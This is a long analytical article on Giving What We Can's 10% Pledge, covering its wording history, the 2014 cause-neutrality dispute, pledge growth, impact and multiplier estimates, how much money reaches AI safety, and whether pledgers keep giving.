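# The Giving What We Can 10% Pledge as a Source of Funding for AI Safety and Catastrophic-Risk Work

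## What the pledge asks and how it came to cover AI safety

The 10% Pledge is a public promise to give at least a tenth of one's income, until retirement, to the organisations that can do the most good with it. Giving What We Can (GWWC), a charity that started in Oxford in 2009, runs it. The founders wrote the pledge to fight global poverty. Since the end of 2014, pledgers have been free to fund work on any problem, and some of them choose AI safety, meaning research, policy work and training intended to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Others fund work on engineered pandemics or nuclear war. More than 11,000 people have signed.

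### The terms

People who fill in the form in Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give* promise at least 10% of their earnings to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others". GWWC deliberately used the superlative because most donors already think their charity is effective, as its staff pointed out in 2014. A pledger has to believe that no other organisation would do more with the money. Under the terms in *The 🔸10% Pledge*, donors choose the recipients themselves, and any charity they honestly consider the most effective qualifies.

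The recipient does not have to be a charity. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which housed GWWC until 2024, told pledgers that lobbying groups and groups still waiting for registration could qualify. This matters more for AI safety than for malaria nets because part of the work on AI is lobbying for laws.

The pledge is normally 10% of gross pay. Giving What We Can's *Is the income Pledge based on pre-tax income or post-tax income?* lets donors who get no tax relief on their gifts give 10% of their after-tax pay instead. Students, unemployed people and full-time parents owe 1% of their spending money. Under CEA's rules, nonprofit staff owe the same 10% as other earners. An engineer who leaves a technology company for an AI safety institute at half the salary still owes a tenth of the new salary, and the pay cut does not count as a donation.

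The pledge is not legally binding. The sign-up form describes it as "enforced solely by your own conscience", and Giving What We Can (GWWC) has donation records for only about 30% of pledgers. Pledgers can leave by filling in a form, after which GWWC removes their name from its public list, according to *How can I resign or unpledge for my pledge?*. GWWC does ask for a good reason, however. *How permanent is a giving pledge?* compares the pledge to marriage, which people enter with every intention of staying and sometimes leave. It accepts two grounds for withdrawal, which are hardship and a chance to do more good some other way. Its example of the second is a pledger who wants to found a nonprofit, cannot do so while donating, and could not make up the missed donations within a couple of years. Someone who wants to found an AI safety organisation fits that description well. For those who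 stay, the obligation ends at retirement, although *Is the Pledge until retirement or for the rest of your life?* notes that many members plan to continue giving.

GWWC offers three variations:

- The Trial Pledge is a promise of at least 1% of income for a period the donor picks, from six months to five years.
- The wealth option, which Giving What We Can added in late 2023 for people whose money sits in assets, commits the pledger each year to 10% of income or a chosen percentage of wealth, whichever is greater.
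- Giving What We Can's *The Further Pledge* commits the signer to give away everything above a fixed living allowance, which rises with inflation and leaves out the cost of supporting children or elderly relatives.

Only 22 people appeared under the Further Pledge in an early 2026 count.

### From poverty to "the lives of others"

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, founded GWWC with his wife, Bernadette Young, who was then training as a doctor, and William MacAskill, another philosopher. It opened with 23 members. The University of Oxford (2022) dates the founding to December 2009, though the earliest names in Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* are dated November 2009. Two of those names are Peter Singer and Thomas Pogge, the philosophers whose writing on poverty had moved Ord to act. Singer argues that people who can prevent something terrible with little sacrifice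 ought to do so, whether the victim is a child drowning in front of them or a child dying of disease on another continent. Pogge argues that rich countries help to cause extreme poverty through the international rules they impose, so relieving it is closer to repairing a harm than to generosity. Ord himself pledged much more than a tenth. He decided that he could live comfortably on about £20,000 a year and promised to give away whatever he earned above that.

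The first text of the pledge reflected these origins. *GWWC Pledge History* (jefftk, 2023) traces changes to the wording through Internet Archive captures. jefftk, a blogger, discloses that he is married to a former president of GWWC. In the July 2011 version, signers promised a tenth of their earnings to the organisations that could best use it "to fight poverty in developing countries". Read literally, that excludes an AI research institute unless the donor thinks its work reduces poverty. GWWC seems to have read it more loosely. Its staff said in 2014 that members had given for many years to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival, and one participant in the same discussion recalled that GWWC had accepted donations of this kind since at least 2011.

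Sometime between February and June 2014, the goal became "to help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come". jefftk could find no public discussion of this edit. Help no longer had to make anyone less poor, and people not yet born now counted. Donations to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse without recovery, therefore qualified if the donor thought they were the best use of the money, counting only the benefit to people in developing countries. Someone who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone could easily meet this condition, since most people live in developing countries.

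But readers could easily miss this. At least two people in an online discussion later that year had taken "now and in the years to come" to describe when a pledger would give, and one of them was surprised to learn that any members were funding the Future of Humanity Institute.

The third version, in place by early January 2015, no longer mentioned developing countries. Signers now had to give wherever their money would best "improve the lives of others, now and in the years to come". AI safety, pandemic prevention and animal welfare all qualified without any argument about poverty. The pledge had become "cause-neutral", a term from effective altruism. That movement, which grew up partly around GWWC, tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good. Edits since then have been small. In 2020 and 2022 GWWC added blanks for signers to fill in a percentage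 and dates, and the current version no longer includes the phrase about the years to come.

### The dispute of 2014

Michelle Hutchinson presented the last of these changes to the public on 22 October 2014, in a post for Giving What We Can. Singer and MacAskill each had a book on effective altruism due the following year, and GWWC expected many interested readers and wanted one concrete thing to ask of them. If every cause had its own pledge, the movement would divide by cause, and a donor who changed her mind about factory farming or AI would have to leave one pledge and join another. GWWC considered letting another organisation host a cause-neutral pledge, but rejected this because that organisation would have to rebuild the software, membership and reputation from nothing. It also rejected running two pledges. An earlier second pledge, for people who wanted to promise a share of a future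 pay rise, had attracted few people and mostly caused confusion.

The proposed new wording changed less for donors worried about AI than it appeared to. Giving What We Can expected it to make little difference to people focused on the long-run future, because the pledge already covered future people. The donors it formally let in were those who gave to animal charities. Even so, several people said they had not taken the original pledge because they did not want to commit to fighting poverty for life, whatever they thought of that cause at the time. One had said he would not sign the old text, but he withdrew his objection and became less keen on the change after learning that preventing catastrophes already counted. Another participant thought the official reading was too strained. He argued that somebody who cares about the very long term is not in any ordinary sense helping "people in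 developing countries", and that most listeners would suspect a pledger who claimed otherwise of misrepresenting the promise. This seems right, and it is the best case for the new wording where AI safety is concerned, because a public promise loses much of its force if the person who made it has to explain that it doesn't mean what it appears to say.

Supporters also pointed out that a pledge is a commitment device, which makes it harder to abandon an intention later. Donors to AI research can lose motivation as easily as donors to malaria charities, so there was little reason to offer the pledge to only one group.

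Opponents worried mainly that the change would weaken Giving What We Can's (GWWC's) focus on poverty and its public appeal. One critic replying to GWWC feared that the poverty mission would be "incrementally hollowed out" to make room for people who regarded poverty as a distraction from something far more important. Another, who had joined precisely because GWWC was not a club for effective altruists in general, predicted that its research would follow its members' interests. He observed that a churchgoer who sincerely believed in evangelism could also sign the new text. Practically everyone agrees that helping the very poor is good, but work on AI risk struck most people in 2014 as odd, and critics thought GWWC would be lending its reputation to causes that had not earned it. At least one person who had been seriously considering the pledge said the change would probably put them off.

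Hutchinson reported that the members who replied, on Facebook and by email, were about evenly split. She found this encouraging, since people who dislike a proposal are usually quicker to write in. Others suspected that members felt awkward about disagreeing in public, and a survey of existing members could not reach people whom the old wording had kept from joining. GWWC had 644 members at the time, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation working on AI risk, ranked 42nd of the 43 charities on GWWC's list by the amount members had given. AI work received a very small part of members' donations then, and the argument was about what the pledge might become.

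The staff and trustees went ahead in early December. Few new donors to AI followed. Ravi Patel, a medical student at Cambridge, was independently running a New Year pledge drive on Facebook. Of the 83 people who joined through it in December and January, seven said they planned to give to something other than poverty, as did about seven others who joined by other routes in those months.

In the long run, the critics were right about focus. GWWC had promised to go on evaluating only poverty charities, broadly understood. Its 2026 strategy describes the goal as a world "without preventable suffering or existential risk", and it now recommends giving options in animal welfare and catastrophic risk alongside global health. Whether this is a loss depends on which cause one favours. The fear about appeal looks weaker, because the number of new pledges rose quickly over the next two years, although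 nobody can know how many people would have signed the old text.

### Growth

The table shows the number of 10% Pledges by the year they start, using data that Giving What We Can compiled for its evaluation of 2023 and 2024.

| Start year | Pledges | Start year | Pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 33 | 2017 | 920 |
| 2010 | 37 | 2018 | 618 |
| 2011 | 98 | 2019 | 533 |
| 2012 | 102 | 2020 | 1,043 |
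| 2013 | 117 | 2021 | 1,231 |
| 2014 | 399 | 2022 | 1,520 |
| 2015 | 687 | 2023 | 584 |
| 2016 | 979 | 2024 | 790 |

Counts by signing date differ slightly from counts by start date, because a pledger can backdate the pledge to cover earlier income or set it to begin later. GWWC registered 1,450 new pledges in 2023 and 2024, while 1,374 pledges had a start date in those years. Over the same period, 103 pledges ended.

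The number of new pledges nearly halved between 2016 and 2019, almost tripled by 2022, and then fell by more than 60% in a single year. Trial Pledges also fell by about half in 2023, from 978 to 481, so the decline was not limited to lifetime pledges. The median age of people who started a pledge in 2023 or 2024 was 27, so a typical new pledger would give for roughly four decades if they kept the pledge.

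In July 2024, Giving What We Can changed the name of its pledge from the Giving What We Can Pledge to the 10% Pledge (Giving What We Can, 2024). People kept confusing the old name with the Giving Pledge for billionaires, and partner organisations found it awkward to promote. GWWC also became legally separate from CEA that year and now consists of two charities, one British and one American. It hoped to have 10,000 active pledgers by the end of 2024 but announced the 10,000th about eight months later, in its *August News* (Giving What We Can, 2025).

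About 1,100 people took the pledge in 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *Strengthening foundations & accelerating growth* (2026). Booths at effective altruism conferences and partnerships with other organisations brought in around 30% of them. The most recent total on GWWC's members page in 2026 is 11,409 pledgers, including the few who have taken the Further Pledge. Another 1,777 people are on a Trial Pledge.

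Giving What We Can aims for roughly 1,500 new pledges in 2026, more than 20,000 pledgers by the end of 2028, and a million by 2040, who would together give $3 billion a year. That is $3,000 each, a tenth of a fairly modest salary in a rich country, so the hard part is recruiting enough people. Growing from 20,000 pledgers to a million by 2040 would take an increase of around 40% a year for more than a decade.

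## How much pledgers give and how much reaches AI safety

Giving What We Can (GWWC) reports that pledgers recorded about $66.9 million in donations over 2023 and 2024. That total is in 2024 dollars and covers both 10% Pledges and Trial Pledges, but it excludes four pledgers who average more than $1 million a year. GWWC usually publicises a larger figure, which its *2025 Impact evaluation* gives as over $80 million a year from roughly 20,000 people. Many of those people have never taken a pledge, and donors without a pledge gave about $22 million a year through GWWC's website in 2023 and 2024.

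A small number of people give much of this money. In 2023, 18 major donors who had pledged before that year recorded $6.2 million, which excludes gifts from anyone who averages over $1 million. The other 2,826 pledgers who recorded a gift gave $22.3 million, or about $7,900 each. Giving What We Can found that fewer than 1% of all its donors from 2020 to 2022 gave half the money. If a few of the largest donors changed their minds about AI, the amount reaching AI safety could change a lot.

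### From $100,000 to $15,000

GWWC expects the average new pledger to give about $100,000 before retiring, and it credits itself with about $15,000 of that. Both estimates come from *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025). Whitfield was a member of GWWC's research team, so the evaluation is not independent, although GWWC has published the spreadsheet and the code.

The calculation begins with people who record donations. Those who pledged between 2020 and 2023 and record anything at all give $8,491 a year on average. Whitfield holds that amount constant for 35 years, roughly from age 30 to 65, and multiplies it by the share of pledgers still recording donations *t* years after they pledge:

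P(t) = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^t

The share starts at 59.4% and falls quickly towards 27.8%. The total over 35 years is $88,199 per pledge, and the table shows how that sum changes. The pessimistic column uses the values that Whitfield thinks a reasonable sceptic would choose.

| Step | Best guess | Running total | Pessimistic | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded lifetime donations | | $88,199 | | $88,199 |
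| Add unrecorded gifts | × 1.14 | $100,600 | × 1.00 | $88,199 |
| Discount future gifts | 3.5% a year | $60,960 | 5% a year | $44,672 |
| Keep gifts to highly effective recipients | × 0.77 | $47,192 | × 0.50 | $22,425 |
| Keep gifts that GWWC caused | × 0.33 | $15,446 | × 0.26 | $5,824 |

**Unrecorded gifts.** Some pledgers give without telling GWWC, so it surveyed pledgers and asked them to correct its records. The answers suggested that actual giving is 14% higher than recorded giving, but this estimate depends heavily on a few people. Fourteen respondents with $5,000 or less on record for 2023 corrected their figures, raising their combined total from $27,900 to $182,540. Only 10% of the people with nothing on record replied, compared with 70% of those with more than $25,000. For the most heavily weighted survey, Whitfield assumes that errors in both directions cancel out among people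 who did not reply.

The 3.5% discount rate comes from the British government's guidance on appraising public spending. GWWC discounts later donations because a charity that receives money early can invest it and spend it later. People who expect advanced AI soon would discount much more steeply, since a donation to AI safety in 2050 may come too late to help. Under Whitfield's formula, the average new pledger gives only about $20,000 of the $100,600 in the first five years.

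The 77% is the estimated share of pledgers' donations that goes to charities and funds classed as highly effective. A charity or fund qualifies if GWWC recommends it or supports it on its donation platform, if an evaluator such as GiveWell (which researches global health charities) recommends it, or if it helps other people give effectively. GWWC's staff checked the 100 organisations that received the most from pledgers and a random sample of 30 others. About 91% of the money going to the top 100 qualified, but only 52% of the money going to the random sample did. Whitfield then assumed that unrecorded gifts are half as likely to qualify as recorded ones.

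This works badly for young fields. If a pledger funds a new AI safety group that no evaluator has examined, the donation adds nothing to GWWC's estimate, however good the group is. Whitfield acknowledges that many organisations outside the top category may be better than some inside it.

**Counterfactuality.** Pledgers would have given some of the money anyway. GWWC's main survey asked them roughly what fraction of their pledge donations they would still have made if they had never encountered GWWC. They chose from several bands, and Whitfield turned each band into a number. If a pledger would have given "roughly half as much", for example, GWWC took credit for half of that person's donations. Of the 261 people who answered, 17 had no idea. The other 244 answers, weighted by donation size, implied that GWWC had caused about 55% of the donations. A second survey asked for dollar amounts, and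 its 130 responses produced almost the same result.

People who credit GWWC with changing their lives are probably more likely to answer its emails, and only 42% of those invited to the main survey replied. Whitfield therefore assumes that GWWC had half as much influence on those who didn't reply. This lowers the two results to 40% and 38%, though Whitfield admits there is no strong reason for choosing a half. Whitfield then gives some weight to older surveys, which had produced a lower figure, and arrives at 37% for ordinary pledgers.

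Major donors credit GWWC with much less. GWWC contacted 29 of them, and 19 replied. Two who gave more than $1 million a year said GWWC had made no difference to the amount, and Whitfield dropped every pledger at that level from the evaluation. The other 17 attributed 16% of their giving to GWWC, or about 14% after the discount for non-response. Since major donors supply about a fifth of the remaining money, including them lowers the overall figure to 33%.

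The counterfactual figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It relies on people imagining what they would have done if they had never heard of GWWC, and they may want to please the organisation asking them. GWWC also takes full credit for a donation that required both its own influence and GiveWell's, and GiveWell could do the same. This rule is sensible when GWWC is deciding whether to work with a donor, but it means that the amounts claimed by several organisations can add up to more than donors gave. This overcounting may be worse for AI safety, where donors have often encountered several parts of the effective altruism movement before they give.

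### The giving multiplier

GWWC judges itself by its giving multiplier, the number of dollars it causes to reach highly effective charities for each dollar it spends. Giving What We Can's *Our impact* points out that a multiplier below 1x would mean GWWC's funders could do more good by giving to those charities directly.

Whitfield estimated the value of the pledge for 2023 and 2024 in two ways. The first estimate was that existing pledgers gave $19.3 million in those years because of GWWC, and the second was that new pledgers will give $21.6 million over their lifetimes because of it. Adding the two would count the same donations twice over time, so Whitfield used the average, $20.4 million. Whitfield then added $7.0 million from donors without a pledge, subtracted $3.9 million for what GWWC's staff could have earned and donated in other jobs, and divided the total by GWWC's spending, also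 $3.9 million, to get a multiplier of 6x.

If every assumption is pessimistic, the multiplier is 0.9x. Whitfield considers this very unlikely, because GWWC would have to be wrong about every assumption in the same direction.

The estimate for 2020 to 2022 was much higher, at 30x, with a pessimistic figure of 9x. Much of the fall came from Giving What We Can's spending, which rose from about $760,000 to $2 million a year, partly because of the cost of separating from its parent organisation. At the old level of spending, the 2023–2024 multiplier would have been about 17x. The slump in new pledges also lowered the multiplier, and Whitfield attributes that slump partly to slower growth in effective altruism as a whole.

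The rest of the fall comes from changes in method. GWWC used to assume that average giving per pledger holds steady over time, but now expects it to decline. It also stopped taking credit for donations from people without a pledge who give $140,000 or more in a year, after five of the largest such donors attributed almost none of their giving to GWWC. Whitfield thinks some of these corrections apply to the earlier period too, so 30x was probably too high. In 2025, GWWC caused $16 million of donations at a cost of $2.3 million, a multiplier of 7x.

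These are averages over everything GWWC spends. Someone deciding whether to fund GWWC needs to know what an extra dollar would achieve, and outside estimates of that vary widely. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), a research group separate from CEA, forecast that each extra dollar in 2025 would raise about $13 for GiveWell's top charities, revised from $14 after it found an error. Its lower and upper bounds were $0 and $100. CEARCH supplemented GWWC's surveys with evidence from comparable cases and included some benefits that GWWC leaves out, such as donations after retirement. When one reader changed the discount rate in CEARCH's spreadsheet to about 10%, the original $14 estimate fell to $8.

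Vasco Grilo, who had earlier done his own analysis of GWWC's impact, calculated from CEARCH's figures, in an exchange with Whitfield, that the marginal multiplier was only 17.6% of GWWC's overall multiplier. For 2023 and 2024, when the overall multiplier was 6x, that would make the marginal multiplier about 1x, or roughly break-even. Whitfield expected the marginal multiplier to be much closer to the overall one, and Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* sets an aim of at least 5x for both.

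CEARCH's 13x estimate looks too optimistic. GWWC's own average for the same year was 7x, and extra spending normally achieves less than existing spending, although the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing. GWWC's 2026 results should soon provide more evidence. In the discussion of *GWWC’s 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Grilo noted that GWWC is spending more in 2026, so a multiplier well below 7x for that year would suggest that the additional money is achieving less. Whitfield agreed, but expected some of the results to take longer to appear.

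### The share for AI safety

The multiplier treats a dollar for malaria nets and a dollar for AI safety as equal, provided both recipients qualify. To see how much reaches AI safety, one has to look at donations by cause. GWWC's figures for 2020 to 2022 were:

| Cause | Pledge donations | Other donations |
|---|---|---|
| Human wellbeing | 65% | 43% |
| Several causes, or not known | 17% | 29% |
| "Creating a better future" | 11% | 15% |
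| Animal welfare | 7% | 13% |

The category "creating a better future" includes AI safety and other work on the long-run future. AI probably made up most of that 11%, but this was an informed guess based on which organisations received the money. Some of the 17% may also have reached AI safety, for instance through organisations that work on several causes.

The analysis covered only recipients of more than $500,000 over the three years. Many AI safety groups are small, and a pledger's $5,000 donation to one of them would be included in the table only if other donations brought the group's total above that threshold. The true share for AI could be higher or lower than the table shows, depending on how donors to small organisations differ from other donors.

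The split may also have changed since 2022. One later gift of $10 million to the Giving Green Fund, which supports work on climate change, exceeded the total recorded under "creating a better future" in the earlier analysis. That gift came from outside the pledge, but pledgers who give large amounts could have a similar effect. The ten pledgers who recorded the most in 2023 each gave between about $445,000 and $7 million.

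### How the money gets there

A pledger who wants to support AI safety can give directly to a research or policy organisation, or to a longtermist fund that pools donations and whose managers choose the grants. A fund suits people who work in another field and have no good way to tell a promising research proposal from a poor one.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics. Many of its grants concern AI, but it also funds work to promote longtermist ideas and has considered proposals on long-term institutions. Only part of a donation to the fund therefore goes to AI safety. The fund's managers decide how much, and the share can change from one round of grants to the next.

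Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also advises wealthy donors, runs the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), another pooled fund for catastrophic risks. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, its appeal for donors, suggests that about 2,000 people give through it. Longview's separate Frontier AI Fund is a closer match for donors who want to support only AI work.

GWWC affects this choice through its recommendations. In 2023 it recommended more than 20 charities and more than 10 funds across all causes. In 2024 it cut the list to five of each. Whitfield attributes the cut mostly to a new approach to research, and does not think the dropped programmes had become worse. GWWC now focuses on assessing the evaluators and grantmakers who choose between charities, and bases its recommendations on their work. It also offers its own fund for each main cause, including catastrophic risk. These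 funds pass donations to GWWC's recommended programmes or follow those programmes' advice. A donor to the catastrophic-risk fund relies on GWWC to pick good grantmakers and on those grantmakers to pick good projects.

### An illustration in dollars

If the 11% share from 2020 to 2022 still holds, about $7.4 million of the $66.9 million that pledgers recorded in 2023 and 2024 went to "creating a better future", or $3.7 million a year. AI safety would have received a little under $2 million a year if it got just over half of that, and close to $3.7 million if it got nearly all of it. These estimates exclude the four largest pledgers, any one of whom could raise the total substantially by funding AI safety.

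Applying the same 11% to the roughly $15,000 in donations that GWWC causes per new pledge gives $1,650. By Whitfield's formula, only about $500 of that would arrive within five years. These figures are averages across thousands of people, most of whom probably give nothing to AI safety. Someone who earns $150,000 and gives the full 10% to AI safety contributes $15,000 a year, so recruiting one such person helps the field far more than recruiting an average pledger.

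The calculation also assumes that GWWC influences AI safety donors as much as it influences global health donors. It may well influence AI safety donors less, because people worried enough about AI to fund work on it have often heard the case for doing so elsewhere and might have given without a pledge.

For a funder who values only work on the long-run future, the multiplier is about 0.8x (11% of 7x), so a dollar spent on GWWC would move less than a dollar to that work. Such a funder would do better to give directly to an AI safety organisation, unless GWWC also leads people to work in the field, an effect its evaluations do not try to measure.

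## Whether a lifetime promise keeps people giving

By the second year after signing, fewer than half of pledgers record a donation. Giving What We Can (GWWC) allows for this in its estimate that an average pledger gives $100,000 before retiring. The pledge could still be worth taking if many of those who record nothing are giving anyway, or if those who keep giving would have given less without the pledge.

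### How a promise without penalties could work

The 10% Pledge has no legal force, so anything that holds pledgers to it must be psychological or social. Pledgers may come to see giving a tenth as part of who they are. Their names are on a public list, and GWWC strongly encourages but does not require them to record their donations. The fixed percentage may also help, because pledgers only have to decide where to give, whereas donors who choose a new amount each December can always find a reason to give less.

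Economists have studied weaker promises of this kind. *The Pledging Puzzle* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2021) examines why charities accept pledges that donors can revoke. Suppose a gift costs 1 and brings the donor satisfaction worth *v*. The donor would rather give today than next week if *v* is above 1, and would rather not give at all if *v* is below 1, so nobody would pledge.

Pledging starts to make sense once refusing a request is unpleasant. In Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's simpler model, refusing now causes discomfort *s*, and backing out later causes discomfort λ*s*, where λ is at least 1 because breaking a promise feels at least as bad as refusing. People give next week's feelings a weight of δ, which is below 1. If δλ is also below 1, someone who doesn't want to give will find it more comfortable to pledge and back out than to refuse. The full model adds people's wish to look generous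 to themselves and to others. In it, the most generous people give at once, less generous people pledge and pay, and the rest either refuse or pledge and back out.

They tested this on 512 people at the University of California, San Diego, who came to two sessions a week apart. In the first session, the researchers asked for $5 for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Africa. Participants who pledged knew that the researchers would ask again the following week and that they could change their minds. The results for people who received no further message were:

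| Options besides refusing | Gave at once | Pledged | Pledgers who backed out | Gave in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give now | 31% | – | – | 31% |
| Pledge | – | 66% | 47% | 35% |
| Give now or pledge | 21% | 48% | 71% | 35% |

Offering a pledge doubled the number of people who said yes but raised the share who eventually gave by only about four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A thank-you email, sent to a random selection of pledgers within hours of the pledge, had a larger effect among people who could have given at once but pledged instead. It cut the share who backed out from 71% to 48%, a result on the edge of significance. The share who eventually gave was about 15 points higher in that group than among people who could only give immediately. The email made little difference when pledging was the only way to give.

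Giving $5 to a charity that a researcher has just described is very different from giving a tenth of one's income for decades. Most pledgers probably did not sign to escape an awkward request, although those who signed at a conference booth were closer to the laboratory situation. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about GWWC. The effect of the email is more useful, since it suggests that contact after the promise may matter more than the promise.

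It is also unclear how many donors want to be bound. In two other experiments that followed people over time, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia found that inconsistent donors more often wanted flexibility than commitment. A substantial minority were tempted in the moment to give, rather than not to give.

### What GWWC's records show

The table gives the share of pledgers with any donation on record, using figures from Giving What We Can.

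| Pledge began | Pledgers | First year | Third year | Fifth year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 33 | 33% | 67% | 58% | 21% (15th) |
| 2013 | 110 | 59% | 45% | 36% | 28% (11th) |
| 2016 | 960 | 48% | 34% | 31% | 27% (8th) |
| 2018 | 605 | 58% | 34% | 26% | 23% (6th) |
| 2020 | 1,018 | 71% | 42% | – | 37% (4th) |

About 30% of pledgers in recent cohorts record a donation five years after pledging. Whitfield assumes that this share levels off at 27.8%, which is probably too high. Every cohort from 2014 to 2018 was already below that level in its latest year, and the share for the 2018 cohort was still falling by about three percentage points a year. In its 2025 evaluation, Giving What We Can also found that attrition is faster than it had estimated.

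The amount donated has held up better than the number of donors. In the 2009 cohort, 22 people recorded an average of about $21,000 in their third year, and seven people recorded an average of about $72,000 in their fifteenth. After adjusting for inflation, those seven gave slightly more in total than the 22 had given twelve years earlier. The average can rise without anyone giving more, though, if small donors stop giving and larger donors continue.

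This pattern helps explain why GWWC changed its view of how giving per pledger changes over time. Its researchers expected to find a decline when they evaluated 2020 to 2022. They were surprised to find that the average held steady or rose slightly, because larger gifts from those who kept giving offset the donations lost from those who stopped. For the next evaluation, Whitfield modelled the number of donors separately from the size of their gifts and excluded the small 2009 to 2012 cohorts as unrepresentative. In this analysis, average giving per pledger fell over time. That decline largely accounts for the drop in GWWC's estimate of the donations it causes per pledge, from $22,000 in *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)* to about $15,000.

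Pledgers who started in 2017 recorded average donations of about $2,600 each in their first year and almost exactly the same in their seventh, counting those who recorded nothing. For those who started in 2020, the average fell from $5,600 in the first year to $3,300 by the fourth. The newer cohorts are much more like the people GWWC recruits today, so it is safer to assume that giving will decline, even though the 2025 evaluation found that pledgers who stay give more over time.

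Some of the recorded donations may never have happened. Pledgers can enter a recurring gift once, and until recently GWWC's system counted it every year unless they cancelled it. These entries made up about 20% of recorded pledge donations in 2023 and 2024. Whitfield's preliminary check suggested that counting only the recurring gifts pledgers had confirmed could lower recorded lifetime donations by 20% or more.

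### The pledgers who record nothing

Some people keep the pledge without recording their gifts. One pledger described giving for ten years while barely reporting anything, but a single account doesn't show how common this is.

About 5,300 pledgers had no donations on record for 2023. Only 48 of them answered GWWC's survey, and 28 of those said they had given to highly effective charities. Taken at face value, the answers implied that GWWC was missing almost $25 million in donations for that year. Whitfield found this implausible, so he emailed 50 of the people who had not answered the survey and also messaged 25 of them on LinkedIn. Six reported giving zero, and two others said they had donated but didn't say how much.

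If those six are typical, only about 5% of non-recorders gave, and about 40% of all pledgers donated to highly effective charities in 2023. (Whitfield writes at one point that 40% may not be giving, but the calculation implies about 60%.) With only six answers, though, the share of people who ignored the first survey but still gave could plausibly be as high as 46%. Even then, about a third of pledgers would have given nothing to highly effective charities that year.

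A pledger can go a year without donating and not break the promise. Most people who answered the follow-up said they planned to give later or had lacked the income. Whitfield suspects that people who still intend to keep the pledge were more likely to reply, so the majority who did not reply may include many who have given up.

These figures cannot show whether the pledge itself keeps people giving, because GWWC has no comparison group of similar people who never signed. The third of pledgers who carry on might have kept giving without it. The closest substitute is GWWC's surveys, in which pledgers guess what they would have given had they not signed.

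### Whether a trial helps

People unsure about a lifelong promise can start with a Trial Pledge. Of the 4,892 trials that began between 2014 and 2023 and had ended by 2025, 490 (10%) led to a 10% Pledge. In 352 of those cases, the person signed within a year of the trial's end. The rate per person is a little higher because some people take several trials.

Giving What We Can reported in its 2025 evaluation that 10% pledgers who started with a Trial Pledge keep recording donations at much higher rates than other 10% pledgers. As a result, it raised its estimate of the value of a Trial Pledge from about $2,000 to $5,000. One reader replied that many of the most engaged donors they knew had started with a Trial Pledge.

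A trial might build a habit of giving, or show people that they can live on 90% of their income. It also screens out people who discover during the trial that they dislike giving or can't afford it, and so never take the 10% Pledge. People who sign the 10% Pledge directly discover this only after signing, so they count as attrition if they stop. Since the steepest fall comes between the first and second years, former trial pledgers would show lower attrition even if the trial had no effect on anyone.

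Measuring both groups from their first promise would remove this advantage, but it would bias the comparison against the trial, because people who choose a trial are presumably less certain to begin with. Only about one trial in ten leads to a 10% Pledge, well below the 30% of direct pledgers who still record donations after five years. GWWC could find out more by randomly encouraging some undecided visitors to take a trial and others to take the 10% Pledge, then tracking everyone's donations for several years. Until someone does this, the better retention of former trial pledgers is mostly evidence of selection.

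### Promising at 27

In *Contra the Giving What We Can pledge*, Alyssa Vance (2016) argued that a young person has too little information to commit for fifty years. Vance recalled that about half of pledgers had been students when they signed. Effective altruism was under five years old by Vance's count and changing quickly. Vance compared fixing a strategy at that stage to buying a house while changing jobs every month. The median age of new pledgers is still about 27.

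Pledgers can redirect their donations if they change their minds about causes, but the pledge gives them less freedom to stop donating. One participant in the 2014 debate already gave well over 10% but didn't expect to sign even the broader text, because he wasn't confident that donating would remain the best way for him to do good. He thought even a modest chance of wasting a tenth of his income outweighed the likely benefits of signing.

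Vance also objected to the flat rate. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If so, someone earning $30,000 who gives 10% makes the same sacrifice as someone earning $300,000 who gives 10%, but does a tenth as much good. Vance guessed that the best rate was below 1% for many people in effective altruism and perhaps 90% or more for a typical billionaire. Vance added that a member of Congress would do more good by voting slightly better than by spending any effort on donating $17,400.

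Commenters disputed the arithmetic on Congress, and one pointed out that donating takes busy people almost no time if they let an evaluator choose their charities. That addresses the effort of giving but not the sacrifice. A flat ten per cent is easier to remember and to compare with other people's giving than a rate tailored to each person would be. But it is a real cost for somebody on a low salary, for whom a Trial Pledge at a lower percentage seems a better fit.

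### Leaving, and not leaving

Rob Wiblin, a pledger, responded to the worry about lock-in by saying he would withdraw from the pledge if he stopped believing in it. Vance replied that the pledge's wording did not provide for this, though GWWC's current guidance does.

If leaving is that easy, the promise may not bind anyone. A participant in the 2014 debate wanted people who broke the pledge without a good personal reason to face serious consequences, including losing their good standing in the community. He also worried that signing online, rather than on paper as earlier members had, made the decision feel less serious.

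Few pledgers resign. GWWC's retention figures leave out 204 of the 8,631 pledges that began between 2013 and 2023, apparently mostly because those pledges had ended. Far more people stop recording donations but stay on the list. They resemble the laboratory participants who pledged to put off saying no. They also support Vance's complaint that the number of pledges is a poor measure of success because it includes people who give nothing. People who resign, meanwhile, may keep giving. After reading GWWC's evaluation for 2023 and 2024, one pledger wanted to revoke a 2018 pledge because GWWC seemed to claim too much credit, but planned to continue giving at least 10%.

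Harsher rules would probably keep more people giving, but would make others miserable. In the experiment, people who received the thank-you email reported more pressure and regret, although they liked the charity no less. Whitfield guesses that many lapsed pledgers ignore GWWC's surveys because admitting to a lapse is unpleasant. Any promise that affects behaviour probably causes some guilt. That guilt is hard to justify when the pledger is short of money or has found something better to do, and those are the cases in which GWWC releases people from the pledge.

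### Giving early if advanced AI is near

Giving a constant share of income each year suits a problem that will last. Vance complained in 2016 that GWWC's homepage added up promised donations up to about 2060 as if the world would stay the same. GWWC's 3.5% discount rate corrects for this only slightly. A donor who expects advanced AI soon might think there is a 10% or 20% chance each year that AI safety donations stop being useful, either because the danger has passed or because the damage has already happened.

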